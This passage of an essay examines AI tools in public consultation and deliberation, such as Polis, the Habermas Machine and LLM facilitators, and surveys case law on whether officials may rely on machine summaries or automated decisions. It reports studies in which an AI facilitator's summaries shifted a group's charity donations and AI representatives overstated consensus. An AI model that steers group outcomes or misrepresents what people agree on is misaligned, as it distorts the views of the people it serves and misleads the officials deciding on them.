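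4. A machine learning method groups people who vote alike, and a chart shows where the groups agree and where they divide.

The grouping affects what counts as agreement. Suppose 80 people belong to one group and 20 to another. Statement X has the support of 90 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small one, or 74 percent overall. Statement Y has the support of 70 percent of each. A simple count puts X first. Polis's consensus measure multiplies the groups' levels of support, which gives 0.09 for X and 0.49 for Y, so a large group can't produce a "consensus" by itself.

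From 14 February to 17 March 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, ran one of the largest Polis discussions. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that nearly 8,000 residents took part. They submitted 3,940 ideas and, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*, voted 1,034,868 times. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on the Gemini language model, then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

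### Drafting a statement for the group

An AI mediator is a language model that drafts statements meant to capture what a group can agree on. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people. Each question took around 15 minutes:

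1. Everyone privately writes a paragraph giving their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16, and the program holds an election using the predicted rankings. It repeats these two steps to produce several winners.
4. The members rank the winners themselves and privately criticise the one that comes top.
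5. The system writes new versions using the criticisms. The members rank those, then choose between the best old statement and the best new one.

Participants never address each other. Professional mediators sometimes work this way too, meeting each side in private before proposing something everyone might accept.

### Managing whose turn it is

Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform leaves the talking to the participants. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe how it replaces the chair in video discussions among 8 to 15 people:

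- To speak, a participant clicks a button and joins a queue that everyone can see. A turn lasts 45 seconds, after which the speaker can rejoin at the back.
- Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, and the speaker's clock stops while they do.
- When nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, the system prompts the whole room. It also privately prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes.
- Anyone can start a private vote on moving to the next item. If the group overruns an item's time by 20 percent, the system moves on by itself.

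A one-hour session leaves about 40 minutes for discussion after the instructions and a final stage for drafting questions. In a group of ten, that allows each person four minutes, or about five turns.

Nearly all of this is ordinary programming, but AI transcribes the discussion, flags abusive speech to a human supervisor and tracks which arguments the group has neglected. More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025. In the largest exercise, 7,863 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse.

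A randomized trial in Finland also compared the platform with human moderators. People met in person with a human moderator, met by video with a human moderator, or used the platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, which compared the platform with meeting in person, mostly found the same despite more technical problems. Similar shifts in opinion don't prove that the discussions were equally fair, but they suggest that the software did not sway opinions in ways a human moderator would not have.

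### What the Habermas Machine achieved

The Habermas Machine was the first AI mediator tested in large controlled experiments, which involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In one experiment, 75 groups of six each had a member who acted as mediator and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for their greater length. However, the human mediators were amateurs and had no round of criticism to work with, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced professional.

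The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index subtracts the share of the group on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60 and a group split 3 to 2 scores 20. It rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the index by 40 points, so an 8-point rise is equivalent to roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions. In another experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and the index did not change.

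The most interesting finding for fairness is that criticising a draft evidently helped the minority. The researchers used software that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "no" to "yes". They measured the minority's weight by how far each statement sat from the majority's position towards the minority's. The average minority was 29 percent of the group, and its weight in the first statements was 0.29, equal to its share. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. Groups also preferred the revised statement in about two thirds of cases, so giving the minority more weight did not lose much support.

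This measure records which side a statement leans towards, but not the reasons it contains. A statement could move towards the minority by taking a softer tone and still leave out the asbestos. Outside judges found no significant difference between the machine and the amateur mediators on whether a statement included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. People's own views also moved more often towards the majority than towards the minority. Where a group started divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

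A final test imitated a citizens' assembly, in which a representative sample of the public discusses policy. Over three weekly sessions in spring 2023, 200 people chosen to match the UK population discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not shift. Unlike real assemblies, this one had no expert witnesses. Tessler and colleagues checked whether slanted statements had caused the shifts and found no significant link. But the estimate was in the direction expected if they had, and it came from a fairly small number of discussions, so a modest effect remains possible.

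### An AI in the conversation

Most later experiments have instead tested a language model that joins a live text chat as facilitator. Two of them gave groups a puzzle in which each member privately holds some of the facts and the group must pool them to find the best choice. This is a reasonable model of a meeting where one parent knows about asbestos and the others don't.

Alsobay and colleagues found that an AI facilitator got the least active members to participate more and brought out more information. But neither groups with an AI facilitator nor groups with a human one made better choices than groups without a facilitator. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 2026) used a newer model that intervened only when it judged that doing so would help. It could summarise, prompt someone quiet, or argue against an agreement that seemed to be forming too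 fast. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, 2026) had groups divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities.

| Experiment | Groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | 281 groups of five, 70 of them with an AI | More information shared, decisions no better |
| Parisi and colleagues | 293 groups of three | No significant rise in agreement; the AI shifted donations to one charity by 5.5 percentage points |
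| Córdova and colleagues | 138 groups of three, 92 of them with an AI | 56.5% chose correctly with an AI, 32.6% without |

Córdova and colleagues found a large improvement, but they counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with an AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may come from the AI getting members to agree rather than from members pooling more facts.

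The charity experiment bears more directly on fairness. Donations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 points lower when one kind of AI facilitator was present and 3.8 points lower with another, whose main job was to summarise. The transcripts suggest this happened because the AI restated people's proposals, which turned one member's unusual proposal into a figure that the others argued from. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it could matter for many discussions because chairs routinely summarise what people have said.

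Participants preferred having the AI, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, but the spread in how often members spoke hardly changed. In the first of the two studies, Gemini wrote an average of 538 words per five-minute discussion, compared with 116 from the three people combined, and people liked it better than the quieter Claude Haiku. People who only imagine discussions with an AI are less keen. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation (2025)* described tasks such as selecting participants and highlighting arguments as done by either AI tools or human moderators, and found an "AI penalty" for the AI versions. As with AI judges, neither reaction is a good guide to whether the procedure is fair.

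### Who sets the question

Haringey's consultation was unfair because the council left the alternatives out of its booklet, and a discussion can be unfair in the same way. For the Habermas Machine, a language model wrote 10,000 questions based on 175 examples from the researchers, who then removed unsuitable ones. That is fine for an experiment, but a council that chose its questions this way would be deciding what residents may disagree about.

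Warren County asked people what they wanted to see in their community over the next 25 years. According to StateScoop, near-unanimous ideas included preserving historic buildings and bringing in more medical specialists so that residents wouldn't have to travel to Nashville. An open question like this lets people raise options the authority would rather not discuss. But it doesn't require them to say what they would give up, which makes it easier to agree. If the county later has to choose between the specialists and the old buildings, it will need to ask again.

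On the Stanford platform, the organiser writes the agenda, along with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants can talk about anything and decide when to move on. But some of the prompts to quiet members include whichever of the organiser's arguments the group has discussed least, so these prompts never raise an argument the organiser left out. A language model might fill such gaps, though it could not supply a fact that only a participant knows. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions (2025)* reports two trials of a bot that introduces points a group hasn't considered. The bot widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI.

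### Who chooses what people see

In Warren County, residents voted an average of about 130 times each on a list of 3,940 ideas. Each person therefore saw perhaps one idea in thirty, and the software chose which. If few people see an idea, we can't tell how much support it would have had, so fairness depends on how the software chooses ideas and on any moderator's power to remove statements.

The Habermas Machine filters more heavily, since members see only the drafts that win the simulated elections. In these elections, the system predicts what people would support instead of asking them, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out. If it predicts some people's preferences less accurately, it in effect miscounts their votes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues, several of whom built the system, say in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*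 (2026) that this could happen to people who write in non-standard English. They suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

Planners continue to select ideas after the discussion ends. For BG 2050, Warren County's long-term plan, they combined the residents' votes with drafts from groups of local leaders and paid special attention to ideas that appeared in both. This put ideas popular with residents but not with leaders at a disadvantage. A county may reasonably do this, but the AI's report of 12 topics doesn't show it. MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) called acting on the results the real test. The organisers have since extended the method nationwide in a project called "We the People".

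### Does agreement come from dropping the dissent?

Any rule for choosing a group statement determines how much weight a dissenter gets. Suppose five people score two statements out of ten. Four give statement A a 9 and one gives it a 1, while all five give statement B a 6. A has the higher total, 37 to 30, but a rule based only on the least satisfied person's score would choose B. The Habermas Machine counts everyone's rankings equally, and four of the five rank A first, so A wins. After that, the fifth person can influence the result only through the round of criticism.

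Some philosophers object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to produce agreement. A council may learn more from a 3-to-2 split with clear reasons than from a paragraph that all five people can tolerate. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, for example by saying where the group agrees and where it differs. That answers the objection if the system writes such statements, but its training rewarded endorsement, which may lead it to leave disputes out.

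The problem could grow with group size, and nobody has tested the Habermas Machine on groups much larger than five. The 2026 paper proposes seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, merging the 100 statements in groups of ten, and then merging the resulting ten. If each of the three stages kept a lone objection half the time, an objection raised at one table would reach the final statement one time in eight. If five residents raised it at five different tables, at least one copy would get through about 49 percent of the time, assuming each copy's survival was independent of the others. An advantage of the scheme is that anyone could read the statements from each stage and see where the objection disappeared.

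*Habermolt (2026)* addresses a different limit, that people still have to read, write and come back, by proposing that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. Evidence on how such representatives behave is discouraging. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) simulated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each AI agent one participant's starting answer. The AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. About a fifth of the people had never posted anything, while the agents almost always did. Discussing a logic puzzle differs from consulting on a school closure, but an authority still shouldn't treat agreement among AI representatives as agreement among residents.

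### Can people refuse the AI's words?

In Polis, people vote on statements that other people wrote, so the question of whether an AI is leading fairly hardly arises until an AI summarises the result. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave people arguing about politics an assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages, which they could accept, change or ignore. Their partners rated the conversations as better, and the study found no change in policy views.

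The Habermas Machine gives people less control. They can criticise a statement, rank it last or say they disagree with it, but the procedure has no step for a group to reject every version. At the end of a third of the discussions, participants said their own original paragraph still expressed their view better than the group statement. If the council receives only the statement, it will read those people's opinions in words they like less than their own. Attaching the original paragraphs would take almost no effort. Tessler and colleagues (2026) themselves say the machine's statements should be proposals that people can reject.

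They also warn that the system assumes people are sincere. Nothing was at stake in the experiments, but parents trying to save a school would soon learn to coordinate their paragraphs, or to write more extreme ones to try to pull the compromise their way.

### Helping without deciding

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI can extend good deliberation beyond the few hundred people who have so far been able to take part at a time, while everyone else gets a comment form or social media. AI can translate, summarise and keep order for tens of thousands of people at little extra cost, and under their proposal it never draws conclusions for anyone. They distinguish between an AI that finds agreement among positions people have already stated and one that generates a statement for people to agree to. They think the second risks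 substituting for deliberation, which favours Polis over the Habermas Machine.

The charity experiment is a problem for this position, which permits an AI to help by summarising. The AI decided nothing, had no stake in the outcome and mostly repeated what people had said, yet the allocation of money changed. If that result holds up, helping a discussion can't be fully separated from influencing it.

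Human chairs influence discussions too, and Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitators to compare with, so nobody knows whether an AI steers more. Even if it doesn't, its influence could add up across many tables. If 100 human chairs each pushed their own table by around five points in random directions, the pushes would mostly cancel, leaving an average of about half a point. One model chairing all 100 tables could push them all the same way, leaving an average of five points that nobody at any single table would notice.

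This is a reason to give the software as little to interpret as possible. A queue with a 45-second clock requires no judgement about whose proposal deserves repeating, and everyone can see how it works. Early tests of the Stanford platform favoured the visible queue over a weighted one that shared out the time slightly more equally but was harder to follow.

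## May an official lawfully leave the listening to a machine?

If a council uses software to chair its meetings and sort its letters, its councillors may vote on a school closure without having read anything a resident wrote. Courts dealt with much the same arrangement long before computers, because governments have always had too many people for ministers to hear personally. In the older cases an inspector, a committee or a junior official did the hearing, and the judges had to decide how much of it the decision-maker could delegate.

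### The inspector, the Secretary and the dairy board

Shortly before the First World War, the borough council of Hampstead in London ordered the closure of a house it considered unfit to live in. The leaseholder, Arlidge, appealed to the Local Government Board, the central department that supervised councils. An inspector held a public inquiry and reported to the department, and someone there dismissed the appeal. Arlidge never saw the report or learned who had decided. According to Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates, the Board had earlier upheld his appeal over three houses in Camberwell but refused to give him the inspector's report.

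In *Local Government Board v Arlidge* (1914), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against Arlidge. It held that a person appealing to a government department had no general right to an oral hearing before whoever decided the appeal. Lord Shaw thought it a "usurpation" for judges to impose their own methods on officials. Parliament had given the appeal to a department, and departments work through their staff.

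Two decades later the US Supreme Court was stricter. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument, and knew only what his staff had told him. An acting secretary had listened to the oral argument but taken no part in the decision. The Court held that, if the allegations were true, the agents had not had the "full hearing" that Congress required, because "the one who decides must hear". It did not follow *Arlidge*, which it said concerned a different kind of administrative action.

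The same judgment allowed officers to rely on others for much of the work. Assistants could investigate, an examiner could take the testimony, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it. But the officer who made the findings still had to consider the evidence that justified them.

When the case came back in 1938, the Secretary described what he had done. The record ran to about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. He had dipped into it, read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and discussed the proposed findings with his officials. The US Supreme Court was prepared to assume that he had understood the evidence well enough, but it struck down his order because the officials who wrote the 180 findings had also argued the government's side, and the agents had no chance to answer those findings before the final order arrived.

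The clearest statement about summaries comes from *Jeffs and Others v New Zealand Dairy Production Marketing Board and Others* (1967), decided by the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal. The dairy board controlled which factories farmers could supply. A committee held a public hearing on a proposed change of zones and sent the board its recommendations, but its report did not set out what the witnesses had said. The board adopted the recommendations, and the Privy Council held that it had failed in its duty to hear the farmers. The board could have let the committee take the evidence and could even have relied on a summary, provided that the summary was accurate and adequately disclosed the evidence and arguments.

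The three cases are compatible if *Arlidge* is read as a decision about who may hold the inquiry. Someone else may gather and summarise what people say, as long as everything that matters to the decision reaches the decision-maker, who must consider it.

### What has to survive the summary

Two later cases help show what matters enough. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister approved a grant of land to its traditional owners. A mining company had written to earlier ministers to correct an official report that understated how much the grant would cost it, but the department's briefing paper left out the correction. The High Court of Australia held the decision invalid, although the minister personally had done nothing wrong. A minister may rely on a departmental summary, but if it omits a material fact that he is legally required to consider, he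 has failed to consider it.

The English case *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005) concerned a ban on the herb kava-kava. Officials had not told the minister about an expert's favourable view of the herb. The government argued that it was enough for the officials to know, because the law treats a minister and his department as one. Lord Justice Sedley rejected this, holding that the minister himself had to know enough to take account of everything legally relevant. The court still upheld the ban because the missing information was not important enough to make it unlawful.

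Under these cases, the outcome for a school consultation would depend on what the summary left out. If it omitted the 201st letter about traffic, a court would probably not object. If it omitted the only letter about asbestos in the other school, the council would be in roughly the position of the Australian minister, and it would be no defence that the summary was 99 percent accurate. The council also could not argue that its software had processed the letter. If officials' knowledge does not count as the minister's, it is hard to see why information held in a program should count as known to the councillors.

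### Does it matter that the summariser is a machine?

This rule does not require a human to write the summary. The Privy Council was concerned with what reached the dairy board, and an accurate summary by a language model would inform councillors as well as an identical one by a clerk. On this reasoning an authority can lawfully use AI to summarise responses, and the legal risk is that the summary will omit or distort something. The Consultation Institute takes much the same view and therefore advises authorities to treat AI output as a first draft, review it against the responses, and record how they did so.

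But software differs from the "competent subordinates" of 1936. The Secretary of Agriculture could ask the people who had sifted the evidence what they had left out and why, and they could tell him. A councillor can put the same question to a chatbot, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe how it produced the summary. A clerk also tends to notice when a letter is alarming enough to show to a superior at once. An authority can compensate by keeping a named official who has read enough of the responses to answer questions, though this reduces the saving.

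In the 1938 case, the summariser was on one side of the dispute. A similar problem arises when a council asks a language model to summarise objections to the council's own plan, because the council writes the instructions and usually approves the list of themes. The remedy for the stockyard agents would have been to see the findings before the order became final. The equivalent for residents would be a draft summary, published while they could still point out an omission, such as a concern about asbestos. English law imposes no general duty to publish one, and a consultation is not a prosecution. But doing so would take little effort, and the people who wrote the letters are best placed to spot what is missing.

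Summaries work worst when the decision depends on whether to believe someone. The Parole Board had an accurate written account of James Reilly's explanation about the sock, and the UK Supreme Court still thought that fairness might require hearing him give it. An AI's summary of an asylum or benefits interview gives the official the claims without the hesitations, and perhaps without the small details that make a story credible. In such hearings, the summary can at most be a guide to the full record.

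English courts also impose a duty to investigate. In *Tameside* (1976), another dispute about schools, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to decide correctly. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, considers that duty when an official signs off on a machine's recommendation. In a consultation, the duty would plausibly cover the tool as well as the topic, so an official who relied on an AI summary without any idea how often the tool missed things would not have taken reasonable steps.

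The nearest precedent is *Bridges*, a case about facial recognition. As Sales recounts, South Wales Police scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had not satisfied itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased. A council that bought a summarising tool and never checked whether it dropped the objections of people writing in a second language would be open to the same complaint.

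### American agencies and the comment they must answer

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American agencies must answer significant comments on a proposed rule, a duty the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Roughly, a comment is significant if it makes a point that, if true, would call for a change in the rule.

An agency's failure to answer a comment can lead a court to block its rule. *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977) concerned a Food and Drug Administration rule that smoked fish be heated enough to prevent botulism. Whitefish processors commented that this much heat would make their fish impossible to sell. The agency never answered them, and a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the agency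 had probably failed to answer commenters who asked whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out.

When an AI reads the comments, this duty makes omissions easier to detect than the English one does. The agency has to publish its responses, so the whitefish processor can look for its own point, whereas an English resident whose letter is summarised in a table of themes may never know that their point was left out. This advantage shrinks if the agency also uses AI to write the responses. A model can restate an objection fluently and reject it in a sentence, and readers could not tell from the response whether an official had considered the objection.

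Agencies have used software for years to group identical letters from mass campaigns, but their plans became more ambitious in 2025. That July the *Washington Post* reported on slides from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, that described an AI tool for eliminating half of all federal regulations. According to the slides, AI was expected to take over work that included reading public comments. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft rules. If an agency used the same model to draft a rule and to summarise the objections to it, the arrangement would come close to the one that invalidated the 1938 order, because one party to the argument would be writing up both sides.

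Anyone challenging such a process would do better to argue that the official left a point unanswered than to object to the software. American judges seldom let litigants question how an official reached a conclusion. When the stockyards dispute reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time, in 1941, the Court said that the Secretary should never have had to testify about his reading of the record. An official who skimmed an AI summary for two minutes is therefore well protected from such questions, unless the published reasons reveal it. Software may weaken that protection a little, because a program can record who opened which document and for how long, and a court might someday order an agency to produce the log.

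### Has a court ruled on an AI-read consultation?

The people best placed to cite a ruling on this question have not done so. The Consultation Institute argues from *Gunning* and *Moseley*, both of which predate language models in government. In his 2025 lecture on public law and automation, Sales examined two British cases in detail, one of them *Bridges*, and neither involved a consultation. A lower court may have decided the point without attracting much notice, but authorities currently have to reason from the older cases about inspectors and committees.

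The other case in the lecture, *Johnson*, suggests how English judges might react. The system that calculates Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, counted wages in the month they arrived. Some claimants paid near the end of the month sometimes received two salaries in one assessment period, which sharply reduced their benefit. The government defended the rule partly by arguing that automated calculation for millions of people needed simple inputs. The Court of Appeal found it irrational. Judges would probably have little sympathy for an authority that explained it had missed a decisive objection because rare themes did not fit its software.

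### Why Carltona covers officials

Whether a machine may make the decision is a harder legal question than whether it may write the summary. The general rule is that a person given a power by Parliament may not pass it to somebody else. Applied literally, the rule would stop government, because British statutes give ministers millions of decisions a year.

The Court of Appeal dealt with the problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the war, an official in the Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory, and its owners objected that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene held that the minister did not need to, because ministers have so many functions that responsible officials normally perform them, and constitutionally the official's decision is the minister's. Illingworth stresses in *Medieval institutions* that this is not delegation, because the official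 acts as the minister's "alter ego".

Lord Greene's reasons for letting officials act for a minister are difficult to extend to software. He relied on ministers to give important work to officials of suitable rank and experience, and on Parliament to hold ministers to account if they chose badly. A program has no rank, and nobody can discipline it for a careless decision. An official can also recognise that a case is unusual and refer it to a superior without having been told what to look for. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, notes that public law by default makes a human being responsible for statutory powers, and advises lawyers to be sceptical of claims that such powers can be automated until a system can meet the existing standards, including the need to give clear reasons.

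Sales (2024) similarly writes in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* that nobody can assume the *Carltona* principle extends to an automated system, or that a statute allowing an authority to delegate to a person also allows it to "delegate" to a program. He thinks an authority considering automation should first ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions this way. Most statutes give no direct answer, because the legislators never considered the possibility.

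Even human officials cannot always rely on *Carltona*. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of the Northern Irish politician Gerry Adams for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. The law required the Secretary of State to consider each detention order personally, but a junior minister had considered Adams's. If an elected minister could not make that decision for the Secretary of State, software could not either.

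Local councils mostly fall outside the principle and depend on statute. Under the Local Government Act 1972, an English council may arrange for a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council to carry out its functions. Software is none of these, so a council would need new legislation to let an AI decide on school closures or a resident's place in a care home, but not to let an AI advise an officer.

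There is a respectable argument that officials may lawfully rely on machines. A post on American law in Oxford Law Blogs (2017) compared machine learning with the scales and measuring instruments that governments have long used, and concluded that existing law can accommodate it when responsible officials deploy it appropriately. The comparison works well where a rule leaves nothing to judge. If a lorry may not weigh more than 44 tonnes, the scale's reading in effect settles the matter, and nobody thinks the inspector has abdicated. The comparison works less well for deciding whether a prisoner is dangerous or a school is still needed, where the statute gave someone discretion because no measurement could answer the question.

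Sales suggests that courts could instead treat "the will of the computer" as the will of the authority that chose the system, much as the common law sometimes keeps a public body liable for its contractors' negligence. This would make the authority answerable for the decision, but it would not give the authority a power to automate that Parliament never granted.

### When the official only signs

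An authority can avoid the delegation problem by keeping an official in charge and calling the AI's output a recommendation. Courts have long known that the official's control can be a formality. In 1974, a US federal appeals court refused to enforce a National Labor Relations Board order because staff assistants had cast the members' votes on whether to review the case, and there was no evidence that members normally looked at those votes.

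According to Sales, a human decision-maker would need to show that their oversight was meaningful, that they had the authority and competence to change the result, and that they considered all the relevant data. Whether an official can do this depends heavily on workload. An official with 40 AI recommendations to approve in a seven-hour day has ten and a half minutes for each, including breaks. That may be enough for a two-page form, but it is too little for a disputed disability claim with a hundred pages of medical records, where even a conscientious official may be unable to consider all the relevant data.

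Sales also suggests that if an authority cannot explain how its system helped to make a decision, courts could presume the decision unlawful and require a human official to decide again. He suggests that where fairness entitles someone to make representations, courts could insist that the person receives the gist of the factors counting against them in time to respond. He adds that automation may be hard to reconcile with a legal duty to hold a hearing.

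### A letter that decided nothing

In Australia, Mr Pintarich lost a case that raised the question of whether a machine can decide. He owed a large sum in tax and interest. In December 2014 he received a letter from the Australian Taxation Office agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as including interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake and demanded more interest. An official had entered information into a computer system, which generated the letter from a template, and he had not checked the letter before it went out.

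In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly. The tax office's letter to Pintarich was an outward expression, but no official had decided to forgive the interest, so he had no decision to rely on.

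Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision could not stay fixed while automated systems took over work that human officials used to do. People arrange their lives around official letters, and they cannot know what any official was thinking. He considered it contrary to good administration for an authority to issue a letter that looked like a decision and then disown it because of how its own computer worked.

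The authority is better placed than the recipient to use the majority's rule, because only the authority knows how each letter came about. The dissent seems fairer to the recipient on this point. The majority's rule can still protect people from machines, since a benefit refusal that nobody thought about would not be a decision either, and courts that readily recognise machine output as a decision make it easier for authorities to stop using people.

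Australia's parliament has avoided the question in some areas by legislating. Its social security law, for example, lets the responsible official arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the official's own. The law supplies the missing power to automate decisions, but doesn't by itself make them lawful. Australia's "Robodebt" programme calculated welfare debts by wrongly assuming that people earned the same amount in every reporting period. According to Sales, the government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people.

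Language models are likely to increase the pressure on officials to let machines read submissions, because they give officials more to read. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

### European and British rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises with safeguards.

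Much therefore depends on the word "solely". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. When a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had decided. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency, which did, would have no duty to explain it.

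The UK has moved the other way with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most solely automated decisions and keeps tight restrictions mainly for sensitive information such as medical records. According to Huq, since 5 February 2026 an authority that makes a significant decision by automation alone has had to let people get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even when the AI materially influenced the outcome.

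The British safeguards apply to a decision the system has already made, so they let a person make representations only afterwards. The common law usually requires a hearing before the decision because, as the Supreme Court said in *Osborn*, a person should take part in the decision and not merely complain about it. The new rules do not abolish this common law duty, but an authority might easily come to think that it owes only the four safeguards.

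| What the AI does | EU, after SCHUFA | UK, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a benefit claim, and no official looks at it | Automated decision, which needs an exception and safeguards | Automated decision, lawful for most data if the four safeguards exist |
| Scores the claim, and the official nearly always follows the score | Probably an automated decision | Depends on whether the official's involvement is meaningful |
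| Summarises the claimant's interview, and the official decides | Unsettled, since a summary is not a score | Probably outside the rules if the official really decides |
| Sorts residents' comments on closing a school | Outside the rules, since the decision concerns no particular individual | Outside the rules, for the same reason |

The last row means that data protection law does almost nothing for consultations. The EU's AI Act adds little, because its list of high-risk uses does not include analysing consultation responses. The list does include systems that determine access to public benefits and systems that help courts research and apply the law. Developers must design these systems so that the people using them can understand the output and a person can oversee and override them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until December 2027 at the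 latest and loosening Article 22 of the GDPR.

Few people who study the British position are satisfied with it. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector. SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform* reports that basic questions, such as whether an automated system may lawfully perform a particular statutory function, "remain unanswered". In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law on AI "patchy and confused". New Zealand is at a similar stage and has no overarching law on the subject, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

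### Where dialogue itself is owed

In all these cases, the law in principle allows an intermediary between the public and the decision-maker. Canadian law on consulting Indigenous peoples allows much less of this. In *Haida Nation v British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that governments must consult an Indigenous people whenever they contemplate something that could harm rights the people have or credibly claim. A weak claim and a minor effect may require only notice and a discussion of any concerns, while a strong claim and a serious effect require deep consultation and often changes to the plan. A government may delegate procedural steps to the company proposing a project, but it remains responsible for the result.

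The case that bears most directly on AI is *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v Canada* (2018), about the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline to the Pacific coast. Federal officials met the affected First Nations, wrote down their concerns and passed them to the cabinet, which approved the project. The Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval. It objected to the officials' role rather than the accuracy of their notes, finding that they had acted mostly as note-takers, with no mandate to discuss changes, when the law required a genuine two-way dialogue.

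The officials could not respond to concerns by explaining why the government rejected a proposal or by offering to move a section of the route. An AI interviewer that recorded and summarized every concern perfectly for the cabinet would therefore have failed in the same way. The government then sent more officials, with a wider mandate, to hold new talks, and the same court upheld the second approval in 2020.

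If a government gave an AI real authority to offer changes, that would at least answer the court's criticism that the officials could not do so. But the duty rests on the relationship between the Crown and the peoples who were there before it, and Canadian courts describe its aim as reconciliation. A court seems very unlikely to accept that the Crown had acted honourably if it sent software to a First Nation that had asked to speak to a minister. The objection would be much weaker if the First Nation itself preferred to work through such a system.

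AI could still be useful in these consultations. In *Clyde River v Petroleum Geo-Services* (2017), Inuit in Nunavut had asked how seismic testing for oil would affect the marine mammals they hunt. The companies responded with a 3,926-page document that was too large for many residents to download over a slow connection and mostly not in Inuktitut, their language. The Supreme Court of Canada quashed the authorisation for the testing. A system that could translate such a document and find the passage about narwhals would have helped people prepare for a meeting, although somebody from the government would still have had to attend.

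## Must people be told that AI is involved and be able to correct it?

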